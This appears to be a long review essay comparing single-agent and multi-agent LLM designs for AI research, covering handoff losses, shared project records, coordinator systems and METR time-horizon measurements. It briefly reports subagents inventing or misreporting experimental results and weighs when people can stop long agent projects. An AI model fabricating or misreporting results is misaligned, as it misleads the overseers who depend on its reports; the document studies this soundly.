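In June 2025, AI companies gave developers conflicting advice about using groups of agents. Anthropic described a research system in which an orchestrator sent several subagents to look for information in parallel. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers not to build multi-agent systems, mainly because agents that can't see all of each other's work make assumptions that conflict.

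The two companies had different kinds of work in mind. Anthropic's subagents mostly gathered information, and a search for one fact seldom interferes with a search for another. Cognition was concerned with coding, where two agents can each write reasonable code that doesn't fit together.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself argued that much of the apparent advantage of several agents came from using more computation. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic for a fifteenfold increase in token use, though the baseline for that figure was an ordinary chat, not a single agent. The obvious next step was to give one agent the same computing budget as a group.

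### Equal budgets for reasoning

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with groups of agents on questions that require several linked facts. They gave both the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning, and did not count the question or the final answer. A single agent could use all the tokens on one chain of reasoning, while a group had to divide them among its members.

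Their theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that the single agent can see, and $M = g(C)$ the messages that one agent writes for the next. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can leave out evidence about the answer but cannot add any that the full record lacks. A single agent could also write the same summary for itself and answer from that, so the best it can do is at least as good as the best the group can do.

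Like Gwern's trivial proof, this applies only to the best possible behaviour. Real models overlook things in long or confusing texts, so a good summary can help by making the relevant facts easier to find.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of group, using four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families and two sets of questions. In the sequential group, a planner divides the question into steps, one agent after another works through them, and a final agent combines the results. Agents in the other four groups work on subtasks in parallel, take different roles, debate each other, or answer independently so that a judge can choose one answer. The table gives each setup's average accuracy across all models and questions.

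| Arrangement | Up to 1,000 thinking tokens | Up to 10,000 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential steps | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Different roles | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent answers and a judge | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With 1,000 tokens, the single agent clearly outperforms every group. With 10,000, three of the groups almost catch up, but the sequential group still trails by about four percentage points. Those three all have at least two agents working on the whole question, whereas the sequential group depends on handoffs. This fits the argument that handoffs lose information. The near-tie also suggests that the paper's title is a little too strong for groups with a large enough token budget.

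The single agent's advantage also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate scored higher at every token budget, though usually not by enough to rule out chance. With only 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0 per cent and the single agent 29.0 per cent. Tran and Kiela give little weight to that result because neither arrangement produced useful reasoning with so few tokens.

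On the harder questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent and the sequential group both answered the same 265 questions correctly. The single agent alone was right on another 124, and the group alone on 72. The group considered about twice as many people, places and other named things, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent never considered but often led it away from the question. Taking the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy from the single agent's 33 per cent to 39 per cent, so their mistakes differed enough for one to be a useful check on the other.

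Tran and Kiela also tested the agents on damaged text. The sequential group did better than the single agent when they replaced 70 per cent of the text with random words or blanks, but the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. A research agent's record is more likely to contain distracting material than random words, so these results give only limited support for dividing its work.

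With the same token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about half as many visible thinking tokens when it worked as a single agent as when it worked as a sequential group, and the single agent still answered more questions correctly. That strengthens the case for a single agent, although Tran and Kiela warn that the token counts for Gemini are approximate. They also tested the agents without tools, so the result may not apply to research agents, which spend much of their time running code and reading the results.

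*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the literature up to August 2026, also cites equal-compute comparisons as a reason to question whether reported gains come from organisation or from extra computation.

### Peers that share their progress

The usual choice is between one agent that sees everything and a group whose members see only short messages. *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which several agents work on the same question without an orchestrator and share notes through a common hub.

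When an agent has filled 64,000 tokens of its context window, the hub condenses that text into a note on what the agent has established, tried and ruled out. The note replaces the full text in the agent's context. Other agents can see the notes and ask the hub for details from the original text. Hu and colleagues trained the hub based on whether the group succeeded, but left the agents unchanged.

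Using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two AgentFugue agents working as peers answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. A single agent answered 56.2 per cent correctly, and two systems in which a planner directs subagents answered 56.2 and 59.0 per cent. On a set of expert questions from many subjects, the peers scored 49.5 per cent and the single agent 42.0 per cent.

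The budgets were not equal here either. Each peer could take up to 150 turns, so a pair could take 300. The planner systems could use 50 turns for the planner and 100 for each subagent, or 250 with two subagents. That difference is too small to convincingly explain AgentFugue's large advantage over the planner systems. But the main comparison does not include a single agent with 300 turns or a pair of peers that didn't share notes, so it does not establish how much of the gain over a single agent came from sharing.

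One question was when a nineteenth-century shop in Shanghai was founded. An agent had examined six shops and recorded why each seemed not to fit. A second agent read these notes, briefly followed the most promising lead, then tried a direction the first had suggested but not pursued. It found the correct answer, 1853, while the other two gave wrong dates. Research agents could benefit in the same way from a record of failed experiments, if it explains why they failed.

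Shared notes can also spread a mistake. Another question asked for a building that met eight conditions. The correct answer was Fort Henry, but the group chose a prison farm in Texas, even though the agents had recorded in their notes that it failed several conditions. They had also repeatedly described the farm in the notes as the only confirmed match for an unusual clue about a professor's son, and one agent eventually treated it as the closest match.

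AgentFugue supports Drexler's claim that separate systems can exchange much of the information that a unified agent would have. Its agents share memory, and Hu and colleagues trained the connection between them, but no agent has authority over the others. The notes they share are in ordinary language, so people can still read them. In groups of up to eight agents using the same model, each additional agent tended to help less, and the average accuracy of each agent stopped improving at about five.

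### Which research tasks divide well

The optimiser project can show when it pays to divide work. Suppose a laboratory wants to test eight published optimisers. An agent needs an hour to read each paper and write the code, and none of the eight depends on another. If $N$ tasks take time $t$ each, $n$ agents share them equally, and an orchestrator spends time $c$ on the instructions and report for each task, the total time is roughly

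$$T = \frac{N t}{n} + N c$$

A single agent needs eight hours to give the laboratory its answer, while four subagents with five minutes of coordination per optimiser need 2 hours 40 minutes, a third of the time. Total work rises by only about 8 per cent, from 480 minutes to 520.

Now suppose that training with one of the optimisers is unstable, and finding the cause takes eight one-hour steps, each depending on the result of the last. Four agents cannot work on these steps at the same time. If they take turns, seven five-minute handoffs add 35 minutes to the eight hours one agent would need, and each handoff can lose a detail such as the reduced numerical precision in the earlier example.

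Many tasks in AI research are like the first case, including searching the literature, reproducing published baselines and running planned ablation studies. Repeating an experiment with different random starting points also divides easily, but one agent can launch all the runs with a single program, so more agents are hardly needed. For the same reason, giving each of ten subagents one learning rate to test would save little time. Subagents are more useful when each piece requires its own reading, coding or judgement.

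Debugging, redesigning a large program, interpreting surprising results and making choices that interact, such as an architecture and its learning rate, are closer to the second case. A laboratory would do better to keep such work in one context or, failing that, to give every agent the full record. Checking results is an exception. The single agent and the sequential group made different errors, which suggests that a reviewer may catch more mistakes without having followed the author's reasoning. The reviewer still needs access to the evidence.

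Most projects contain both decisions that depend on each other and work that can be divided, which is a good reason to use an orchestrator with subagents. The orchestrator can keep the dependent decisions in its own context and hand out the independent work. A company in a race is therefore under more pressure to merge services when decisions depend closely on one another than when the work is easy to divide.

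When a single agent wins one of these comparisons, the result is evidence that sharing context within a task helps. Tran and Kiela's single agent kept its reasoning about one question in a single context and stopped when it had answered. Kim and colleagues' single agents also worked on tasks that people had chosen for them. A bounded service with a deadline and a budget could have the same advantage. None of these experiments tested whether an agent does better research if it keeps its own goals from one project to the next.

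## What has to persist through a long research project

A year-long research project needs a way to carry its history from one experiment to the next. A single agent could run throughout, or a succession of short-lived agents could read and extend a set of records. If long projects require a single lasting agent, competition will push laboratories towards unified research agents, but if records are enough, bounded services can handle these projects too.

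The difference between someone who has worked on a project for a month and someone who has just started is smaller for AI than for people. Running a language model does not change its parameters, so it retains from earlier work only the text that its harness puts back into the context window. Two copies of a model given the same text are therefore in the same position, even if only one has worked on the project before. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that a persistent agent need not be the model, harness or server that runs it, since its memory and code can move to replacements.

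Many agents are already short-lived. According to *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), subagents in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, last only for a task or a session. Codex saves the subagents' definitions but not the subagents themselves.

### Full context windows and thin summaries

Suppose each step of a research agent's work adds 2,000 tokens of code, output and reasoning to its context. A window of a million tokens is full after 500 steps. If each step adds $k$ tokens and the agent rereads everything at each of $n$ steps, it reads about

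$$\frac{k n^2}{2}$$

tokens in total, which is 250 million here. An agent that sees only 50,000 selected tokens at each step reads 25 million. Reusing stored computation makes rereading cheaper, but it does not enlarge the window.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) observes that researchers have to re-establish a project's state at the start of every session, and that current systems are weakest on projects lasting months. Longer context windows help, but the paper argues that agents also need organised project records.

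Most of an agent's long history is irrelevant to any one step. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 attempts by single agents at 45 command-line tasks, using GPT-5.5 to judge which earlier steps an agent needed at a given point. During the attempts, the number of earlier steps grew from about 5 to about 30, but the number the agent needed grew only from 1.4 to 3.0. The share it needed fell from 33 to 14 per cent.

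Summaries save space, but they can leave out evidence whose importance nobody has noticed yet. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured this loss in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one world, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps. It has to discover that two of the lamps show the correct dial settings and that one button starts a timed operation. A designer can state all the rules of each world in 300 characters.

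Liu compared one agent that played eight "lives" and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents. Each agent in the chain played one life and received only a 300-character note from the agent before it. After eight lives, the chain had reached the level of the single agent after about four. Two further chains show where the loss came from:

$$Q_{\text{one}} - Q_{\text{chain}} = (Q_{\text{one}} - Q_{\text{record}}) + (Q_{\text{record}} - Q_{\text{note}}) + (Q_{\text{note}} - Q_{\text{chain}})$$

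Here $Q$ is the score. In the "record" chain, each new agent receives the complete record of earlier lives. In the "note" chain, it receives a 300-character note whose writer has read the complete record. The first difference was zero, so changing the agent did not lower the score. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note, which is the effect the last difference measures. Letting the writer read the complete record recovered most of the loss for the two stronger of three models, on the worlds where each model had lost the most.

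A rule may become visible only after several lives, so an agent that has seen one life and a short note cannot work it out, and the next agent receives even less of the evidence. Telling the note writers to record evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference. The loss was largest in worlds that a model could only just learn, and for stronger models it occurred in harder worlds. Much research is at the limit of what the researchers understand, so better models may not remove the need for full records.

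These worlds are much simpler than research, though, and the complete record of eight lives is short enough for an agent to read. An agent on a year-long project would have to search its record instead of reading it all, and could miss something.

An experiment on software tasks shows the value of keeping the reasons for earlier decisions. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 tasks and gave its unfinished code to a successor. When successors also received the first agent's full log, the median number of actions and observations they needed fell by 57 to 59 per cent. With a summary or structured notes, it fell by 20 to 46 per cent. The share of tasks they solved rose less, by 6 to 15 percentage points with the full log and by 1 to 11 with notes.

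Successors without a history needed the most work when the first agent had just edited the code in response to a failed test. They could see the edit but not the failure that explained it. These figures compare kinds of handoff with each other, not with an agent that was never interrupted. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, similarly found that structured information about the state of the work helped all six models they tested recover earlier evidence, and helped most of them continue the work.

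### One task through AiScientist

Some projects already rely on written records. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a mathematics project whose agents keep notes on which proof routes worked and which statements turned out to be false. An inexpensive agent searches a library of existing proofs and sends a memo to the agent that writes the new proof, so later sessions don't have to repeat the search. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that software teams keep a record of decisions and the reasons for them, which every agent reads at the start of a session and updates at the end.

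*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a research system built around such records and separate from Sakana's. An orchestrator calls on specialists that read papers, set priorities, write code and run experiments. Each specialist updates the project's files and reports back. When the orchestrator needs the same role again, a new run of that specialist starts by reading those files. The orchestrator works from short summaries and a map of the files.

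Each file has a designated writer and designated readers. Agents can add entries to the logs of code decisions and experiments but can't change existing ones. They can revise plans and analyses, but the system keeps the earlier versions.

Suppose the task is to reproduce a paper about a new optimiser without the original code. The reading specialist writes four files: a summary, a list of data sets and training details, a reconstruction of the algorithm, and the results to match. The planning specialist turns these into an ordered list of tasks. The coding specialist writes the program and notes in its log that it reduced the numerical precision to save memory. The experiment specialist runs the program, finds a higher error than the paper's, and records the gap in another log.

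The orchestrator then assigns more coding to a new agent, which knows nothing about the project at first but can read both logs and connect the high error with the reduced precision. In the earlier example of separate services, that detail was lost at a handoff.

In one run, AiScientist worked on a competition task to detect insults, completing 74 cycles of experiments in 23 hours without human help. Its score rose from 0.903 to 0.982 through 18 successive improvements, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

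Chen and colleagues tested AiScientist on PaperBench, which involves reproducing 20 machine-learning papers, and on MLE-Bench Lite, which has 22 competition-style tasks. Each task was limited to 24 hours and one graphics chip. The table compares AiScientist with the strongest rival system that used the same model.

| Benchmark and model | AiScientist | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench score, Gemini-3-Flash | 30.5 | 20.6 |
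| PaperBench score, GLM-5 | 33.7 | 22.6 |
| MLE-Bench Lite medals, Gemini-3-Flash | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| MLE-Bench Lite medals, GLM-5 | 81.8% | 65.2% |

On PaperBench, AiScientist with GLM-5 cost $12.20 a paper, while the simple agent it was compared with, also using GLM-5, cost $4.90. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 29.5 at $33.05 a paper and beat the GLM-5 version of AiScientist on six of the 20 papers, but those two systems differ in model as well as design.

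On MLE-Bench Lite, Codex and another rival improved quickly in the first hours and then levelled off, while AiScientist started more slowly but kept improving. A laboratory that needs an answer within a few hours might therefore prefer the single agent, even if it would choose AiScientist for a longer project.

### Removing the shared files

When AiScientist ran on GLM-5, removing its shared-file system lowered its PaperBench score by 6.4 points, a little more than half of its lead over the simple agent. The other 4.7 points of the lead came from the rest of the design, including its division into specialists.

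| PaperBench score with GLM-5 | Without the file system | With the file system |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 22.6 | Not reported |
| Orchestrator and specialists | 27.3 | 33.7 |

The missing result matters for the dispute about merging. If a single agent with the same filing rules also scored about 33, the records would be useful but no reason to divide the work among specialists. If it gained much less, that would suggest that bounded specialists make better use of records than a single agent does.

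The files made a larger difference on MLE-Bench Lite, where removing them cut the share of tasks with a medal from 81.8 to 50 per cent, equivalent to losing medals on seven of the 22 tasks. Without the files, the system still produced valid entries and won about as many bronze medals, but it won fewer silver and gold ones. The files therefore helped more with improving a program over many rounds than with getting a first version to run.

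Without the files, the PaperBench runs that scored higher used many more coding and experiment steps. With the files, the better runs spent a larger share of their effort checking results. This is consistent with agents repeating work when they cannot find out what earlier agents learned. However, the orchestrator stayed in place throughout, so the test measures the value of the files and not of the orchestrator's continuity.

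### Arbor's long-lived coordinator

Arbor, a system by Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, keeps one coordinator for the whole project. The coordinator maintains a tree of hypotheses, with broad research directions near the root and specific changes further down. Each node is

$$n = \langle h_n, \iota_n, \mu_n \rangle$$

where $h_n$ is the hypothesis, $\iota_n$ the lesson from testing it, and $\mu_n$ its status, score and a reference to the code.

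To test a hypothesis, the coordinator starts an executor with a separate copy of the current best program. The executor may repair its own code but may not change the hypothesis, because its score would then be evidence about a different hypothesis. The executor returns the result and ends. The coordinator records the lesson in the tree, updates the lessons of the broader directions above it, and decides what to test next. An executor is therefore a service in Drexler's sense, while the coordinator controls the direction of the whole run.

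Arbor's attempt to improve a web-search agent shows how one decision can depend on the reasons for another. Arbor first hypothesised that the agent chose answers that fitted the main clues but missed smaller ones. Stricter checking helped, but a checker could not recover an answer that the search had never found. The coordinator therefore turned to finding more candidates, a change that a list of scores alone would not have explained. The successful design collected evidence from several independent searches. Later tests ruled out sharing a plan between the searches because it made them too similar. Accuracy on unseen questions rose from 45.3 to 67.7 per cent.

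Jin and colleagues compared Arbor with Claude Code over 48 hours. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.6, and their token use was on a similar scale. Arbor did better on all six tasks, four of which appear below.

| What the system tried to improve | Start | Claude Code | Arbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, in steps to a target error (lower is better) | 3,325 | 3,287.5 | 3,237.5 |
| Model architecture, by final error (lower is better) | 1.098 | 1.033 | 1.028 |
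| Command-line agent, by tasks passed | 69.8% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Web-search agent, by correct answers | 45.3% | 53.3% | 67.7% |

The margins were smallest on the optimiser and architecture tasks, the two most like the optimiser project. Arbor accepts a new program only if it scores better on the held-out test that also supplies the final score. This may exaggerate its lead, because some accepted programs will have scored well partly by luck, and the rival agents may not have been able to select programs this way.

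On MLE-Bench Lite, replacing the tree with a flat list of experiments reduced the share of tasks with a medal from 81.8 to 63.6 per cent. The share was 54.5 per cent when the system kept the tree but stopped passing lessons up it. Both versions kept the coordinator, so the evidence again supports the need for organised records more directly than the need for a lasting agent.

The coordinator's memory is also less continuous than "long-lived" suggests. When its context is nearly full, the system may compress the older part of the conversation, so Jin and colleagues instruct the coordinator to treat the saved tree as the "source of truth" and rebuild its view of the project from there. After each compression, it is in much the same position as a new coordinator that has read the tree and a short summary.

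Arbor produces its broadest lessons by summarizing summaries, the practice that caused most of the loss in Liu's worlds. But its tree also keeps the original results and references to the code, so a coordinator can check a doubtful lesson against them.

### Disposable workers without a coordinator

The study by Shen and colleagues that measured how much of an agent's history was relevant also looked at how single agents divide their effort. It used GPT-5.5 to sort the agents' output into duties such as planning, acting, interpreting results and verifying. Verification made up at most 14 per cent of the output and came mostly at the end. When attempts were ranked by how much verification they contained, agents succeeded in 36 per cent of the bottom third and 74 per cent of the top third. Some of this gap may arise because stuck agents have no result to check.

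The researchers then gave the same tasks to six kinds of multi-agent system to test whether separate contexts would help. Agents in these systems went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, mostly by repeating what the group had already tried. Between 4 and 30 per cent of messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them. Newly assigned agents had error rates up to 2.3 times as high in their first two steps as in later ones. These problems add to the coordination overhead that Kim and colleagues measured.

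Shen and colleagues' own system, GAD, stores the plan outside all the agents, in a graph that lists each task, its conditions for success and the tasks it depends on. Each worker receives the original instruction, its own task, its seven most recent steps and relevant results from other workers. It can ask to split its task into smaller ones, but it must cite evidence from its own work. An ordinary program checks these requests and decides which tasks to run next, so no language model oversees the whole project. A separate run of the model, with a fresh context, checks the results.

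With Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAD solved 64 of 89 command-line tasks, while the best single agent solved 51 and the best other multi-agent system solved 58. On 51 difficult software tasks, GAD solved 34 and the best single agent solved 33.

GAD split only 15 of the command-line tasks. It solved seven of those with splitting and three without it, so splitting accounts for about four of its 13 extra successes over the best single agent. Much of the rest probably comes from independent checking and carefully selected context, which also help a worker that does the whole task alone.

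These tasks were not AI research, and they had a five-hour limit and an objective test at the end. For tasks of this kind, GAD is the best evidence here that a system can work without a coordinating agent.

### Drexler's services or Ngo's overseer

All three systems support Drexler's expectation that bounded workers can continue each other's work. AiScientist's specialists and Arbor's executors do most of the detailed work and then stop. The coordinators also needed less special training than Ngo expected, since both systems use existing models with instructions and a harness.

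Records also make it easier to change models. A year-long project will probably outlast the model that started it, and a competing laboratory will want to switch to a better one when it is released. KC and Budathoki tested nine combinations of earlier and later models, and the full log saved effort in all nine. This gives competitors a reason to keep a project's knowledge in a form that any model can read.

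But Arbor's coordinator resembles the overseer Ngo described. It sees the whole project, uses other agents to carry out its plans, and decides which directions to abandon. Its authority was still limited, because people chose the objective, the starting program and the measure of success, and the project ended after two days.

Jin and colleagues report that Arbor was less reliable when progress required a new way of framing the problem. In the architecture task, it recognised that adjusting one setting at a time was no longer helping much, but it could not come up with the larger change needed. Finding such a change may depend on the kind of overall impression that Ngo thought hard to divide between services. A successor that read only the recorded lessons would not have that impression.

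Records can also preserve goals. A series of coordinators could pursue the same aim for years if each worked for a week and added tasks for the next, like the earlier loop of planner and executor. People can at least read and change the recorded plan. Arbor saves a readable copy of its tree, and its coordinator must deal with an operator's instructions before it starts more experiments.

### Replacing the coordinator halfway

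A laboratory could test how much depends on the coordinator by replacing it. Arbor normally runs for up to 20 cycles, so researchers could copy the whole project after cycle 10 and continue it in four ways.

| Coordinator for the remaining cycles | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The original one | This is the baseline |
| A fresh copy with the complete transcript | Changing the agent is costly in itself |
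| A fresh copy with only the tree and files | The original knew something that the records lack |
| A fresh copy with only a short summary | The summary leaves out useful evidence |

Every version would need the same model, executors and remaining budget, with the tokens a new coordinator spends on reading counted against that budget. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment many times, because two runs from the same starting point can differ by chance. They could compare final scores and also count how often a new coordinator proposes an idea already ruled out.

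If the coordinator with the tree and files did as well as the original, a laboratory could replace its coordinator every ten cycles with no loss. That would support Drexler's view that the coordinator's work can be divided too. If it did worse and never caught up, companies would have a reason to keep one agent in charge, or to record much more of what that agent knows.

The timing of the replacement also matters. Let $L(t)$ be the loss in final score from replacing the coordinator after cycle $t$, with the number of remaining cycles held fixed. If $L(t)$ is about the same after 5 cycles as after 50, the loss is like the time spent briefing a new employee, and a long project can tolerate it. If $L(t)$ keeps growing, the original coordinator becomes harder to replace as the project continues, and the pressure to keep a single agent is strongest in the longest projects.

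## How reliably agents complete long research tasks

Arbor's coordinator ran for two days on tasks where a program could score every result. A company that puts an agent in charge of longer and vaguer projects needs usable results from most of them. If agents often go wrong partway, the company has a reason to keep boundaries where a person or another system can stop the work.

### Two questions with unpublished answers

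*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with "shadow evaluations". An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model for tabular data starts receiving a different kind of data.

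Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in a harness called OpenClaw. It ran as a unified research agent, with an orchestrator that could delegate work to subagents. The agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, GPU credits, its own computer and access to the open web. The researchers gave it five days, which they later extended to six. It could send drafts to three outside AI review tools and to a reviewing subagent that saw only the paper. People repaired a fault in the harness and asked for a more readable final draft, but nobody approved the agent's plans or chose its next experiment.

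The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1.

The agents did all the engineering, though. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the 11 coauthors who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix. The researchers found five cases in which subagents had invented or misreported results. The orchestrator, which had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five.

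### Where the agents went wrong

The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. The agents then discarded those hypotheses after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it had tried could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

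Neither agent reconsidered its direction, although each had more than 100 hours left. They could have started again by giving the question to subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But the reviewer listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

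The set-up therefore had checks, but the agent decided how to respond to them. It could even start writing before the required 48 hours of exploration if a subagent rated the exploration as sufficient. A separate reviewing service with the authority to stop the project might have made better use of the same criticism. But it would also need to recognise good research, and two poor papers cannot show whether the AI reviewers could do that.

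The agents also managed their resources badly. Both runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 spent, and one agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent instead spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little for a proper test of the one it chose. It found a real data set that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. However, the second agent's experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution.

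Part of the problem was that the agents lost track of explicit instructions as the harness compressed their contexts. The fault in OpenClaw also reset the detector agent's session 14 times and the personas agent's five times, and the agents then resumed from their project files. Kirgis and colleagues don't think the resets changed the outcome. The run with more resets scored lower, but two runs on different questions are too few to link resets to scores.

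### What two rejections can support

Two papers are a very small sample, and both were empirical work of the kind that top conferences publish. Much of the research inside AI companies may need less originality. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the core researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the negative results. Stronger models might do better, but Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

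The biggest gap for the dispute between Gwern and Drexler is that nobody gave the same model and budget to a set of bounded services under human direction. Such a project could also have failed, but there is some reason to expect it to do better, because the agents' worst mistake came at an identifiable point, when they discarded good ideas on weak evidence. A researcher who read the evidence at that point could have ordered a larger test. A fair comparison would have to count that researcher's time and exclude the original authors, who already know which ideas worked.

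In a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid progress where success is easy to verify, such as in making existing AI systems more efficient. If they are right, companies will first feel pressure to hand over whole projects to agents in that kind of work.

### METR's time horizons

Shadow evaluations take experts days to grade, so they are hard to repeat for every new model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead uses a suite of tasks that a program can score. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays specialists to do the tasks, records how long they take, and runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve of the form

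$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, and an employee who knew the code would often need less. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could share them. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. A single context should help most with tasks like this. But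 these tasks still have a fixed goal and a limit on time and tokens, so an agent that completes one is acting as a service in Drexler's sense.

METR estimated the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original suite, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the interval for that estimate runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In June 2026 it could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert discusses this problem under the heading of cheating.

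The trend in METR's time horizons is more dependable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite, the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide.

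*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, noted that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to find information themselves. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*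 (2026). Agents in the shadow evaluations showed the same combination of capable engineering and weak judgement.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do inside companies. He relies partly on data from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents there independently completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

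### A constant rate of failure

A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most unsupervised work, so a company needs to know how much shorter a task must be before an agent can do it reliably. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

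$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

where $T$ is the 50 per cent horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would happen if a task consisted of many small steps and failing any of them ruined the whole.

To find the 80 per cent horizon, set $S(t) = 0.8$:

$$t_{80} = T \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32\,T$$

An agent with a half-life of $T$ would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about $T/70$. For a half-life of 16 hours, that is about 14 minutes.

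For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. After analysing its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) thought that its 80 per cent horizons should perhaps be about 20 per cent longer and could not rule out 50 per cent. Even a 50 per cent increase would raise the measured horizon to only about 40 minutes.

The gap could arise because some tasks are much harder per minute than others, a possibility Ord mentions in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each task. Its 50 per cent horizon across all tasks is about 4.9 hours, close to that of Claude Opus 4.5. The formula then predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 95 minutes, but the true one is about 44, because failures on the hard tasks lower the success rate even at short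 task lengths. At longer lengths, the easy tasks keep it from falling much further.

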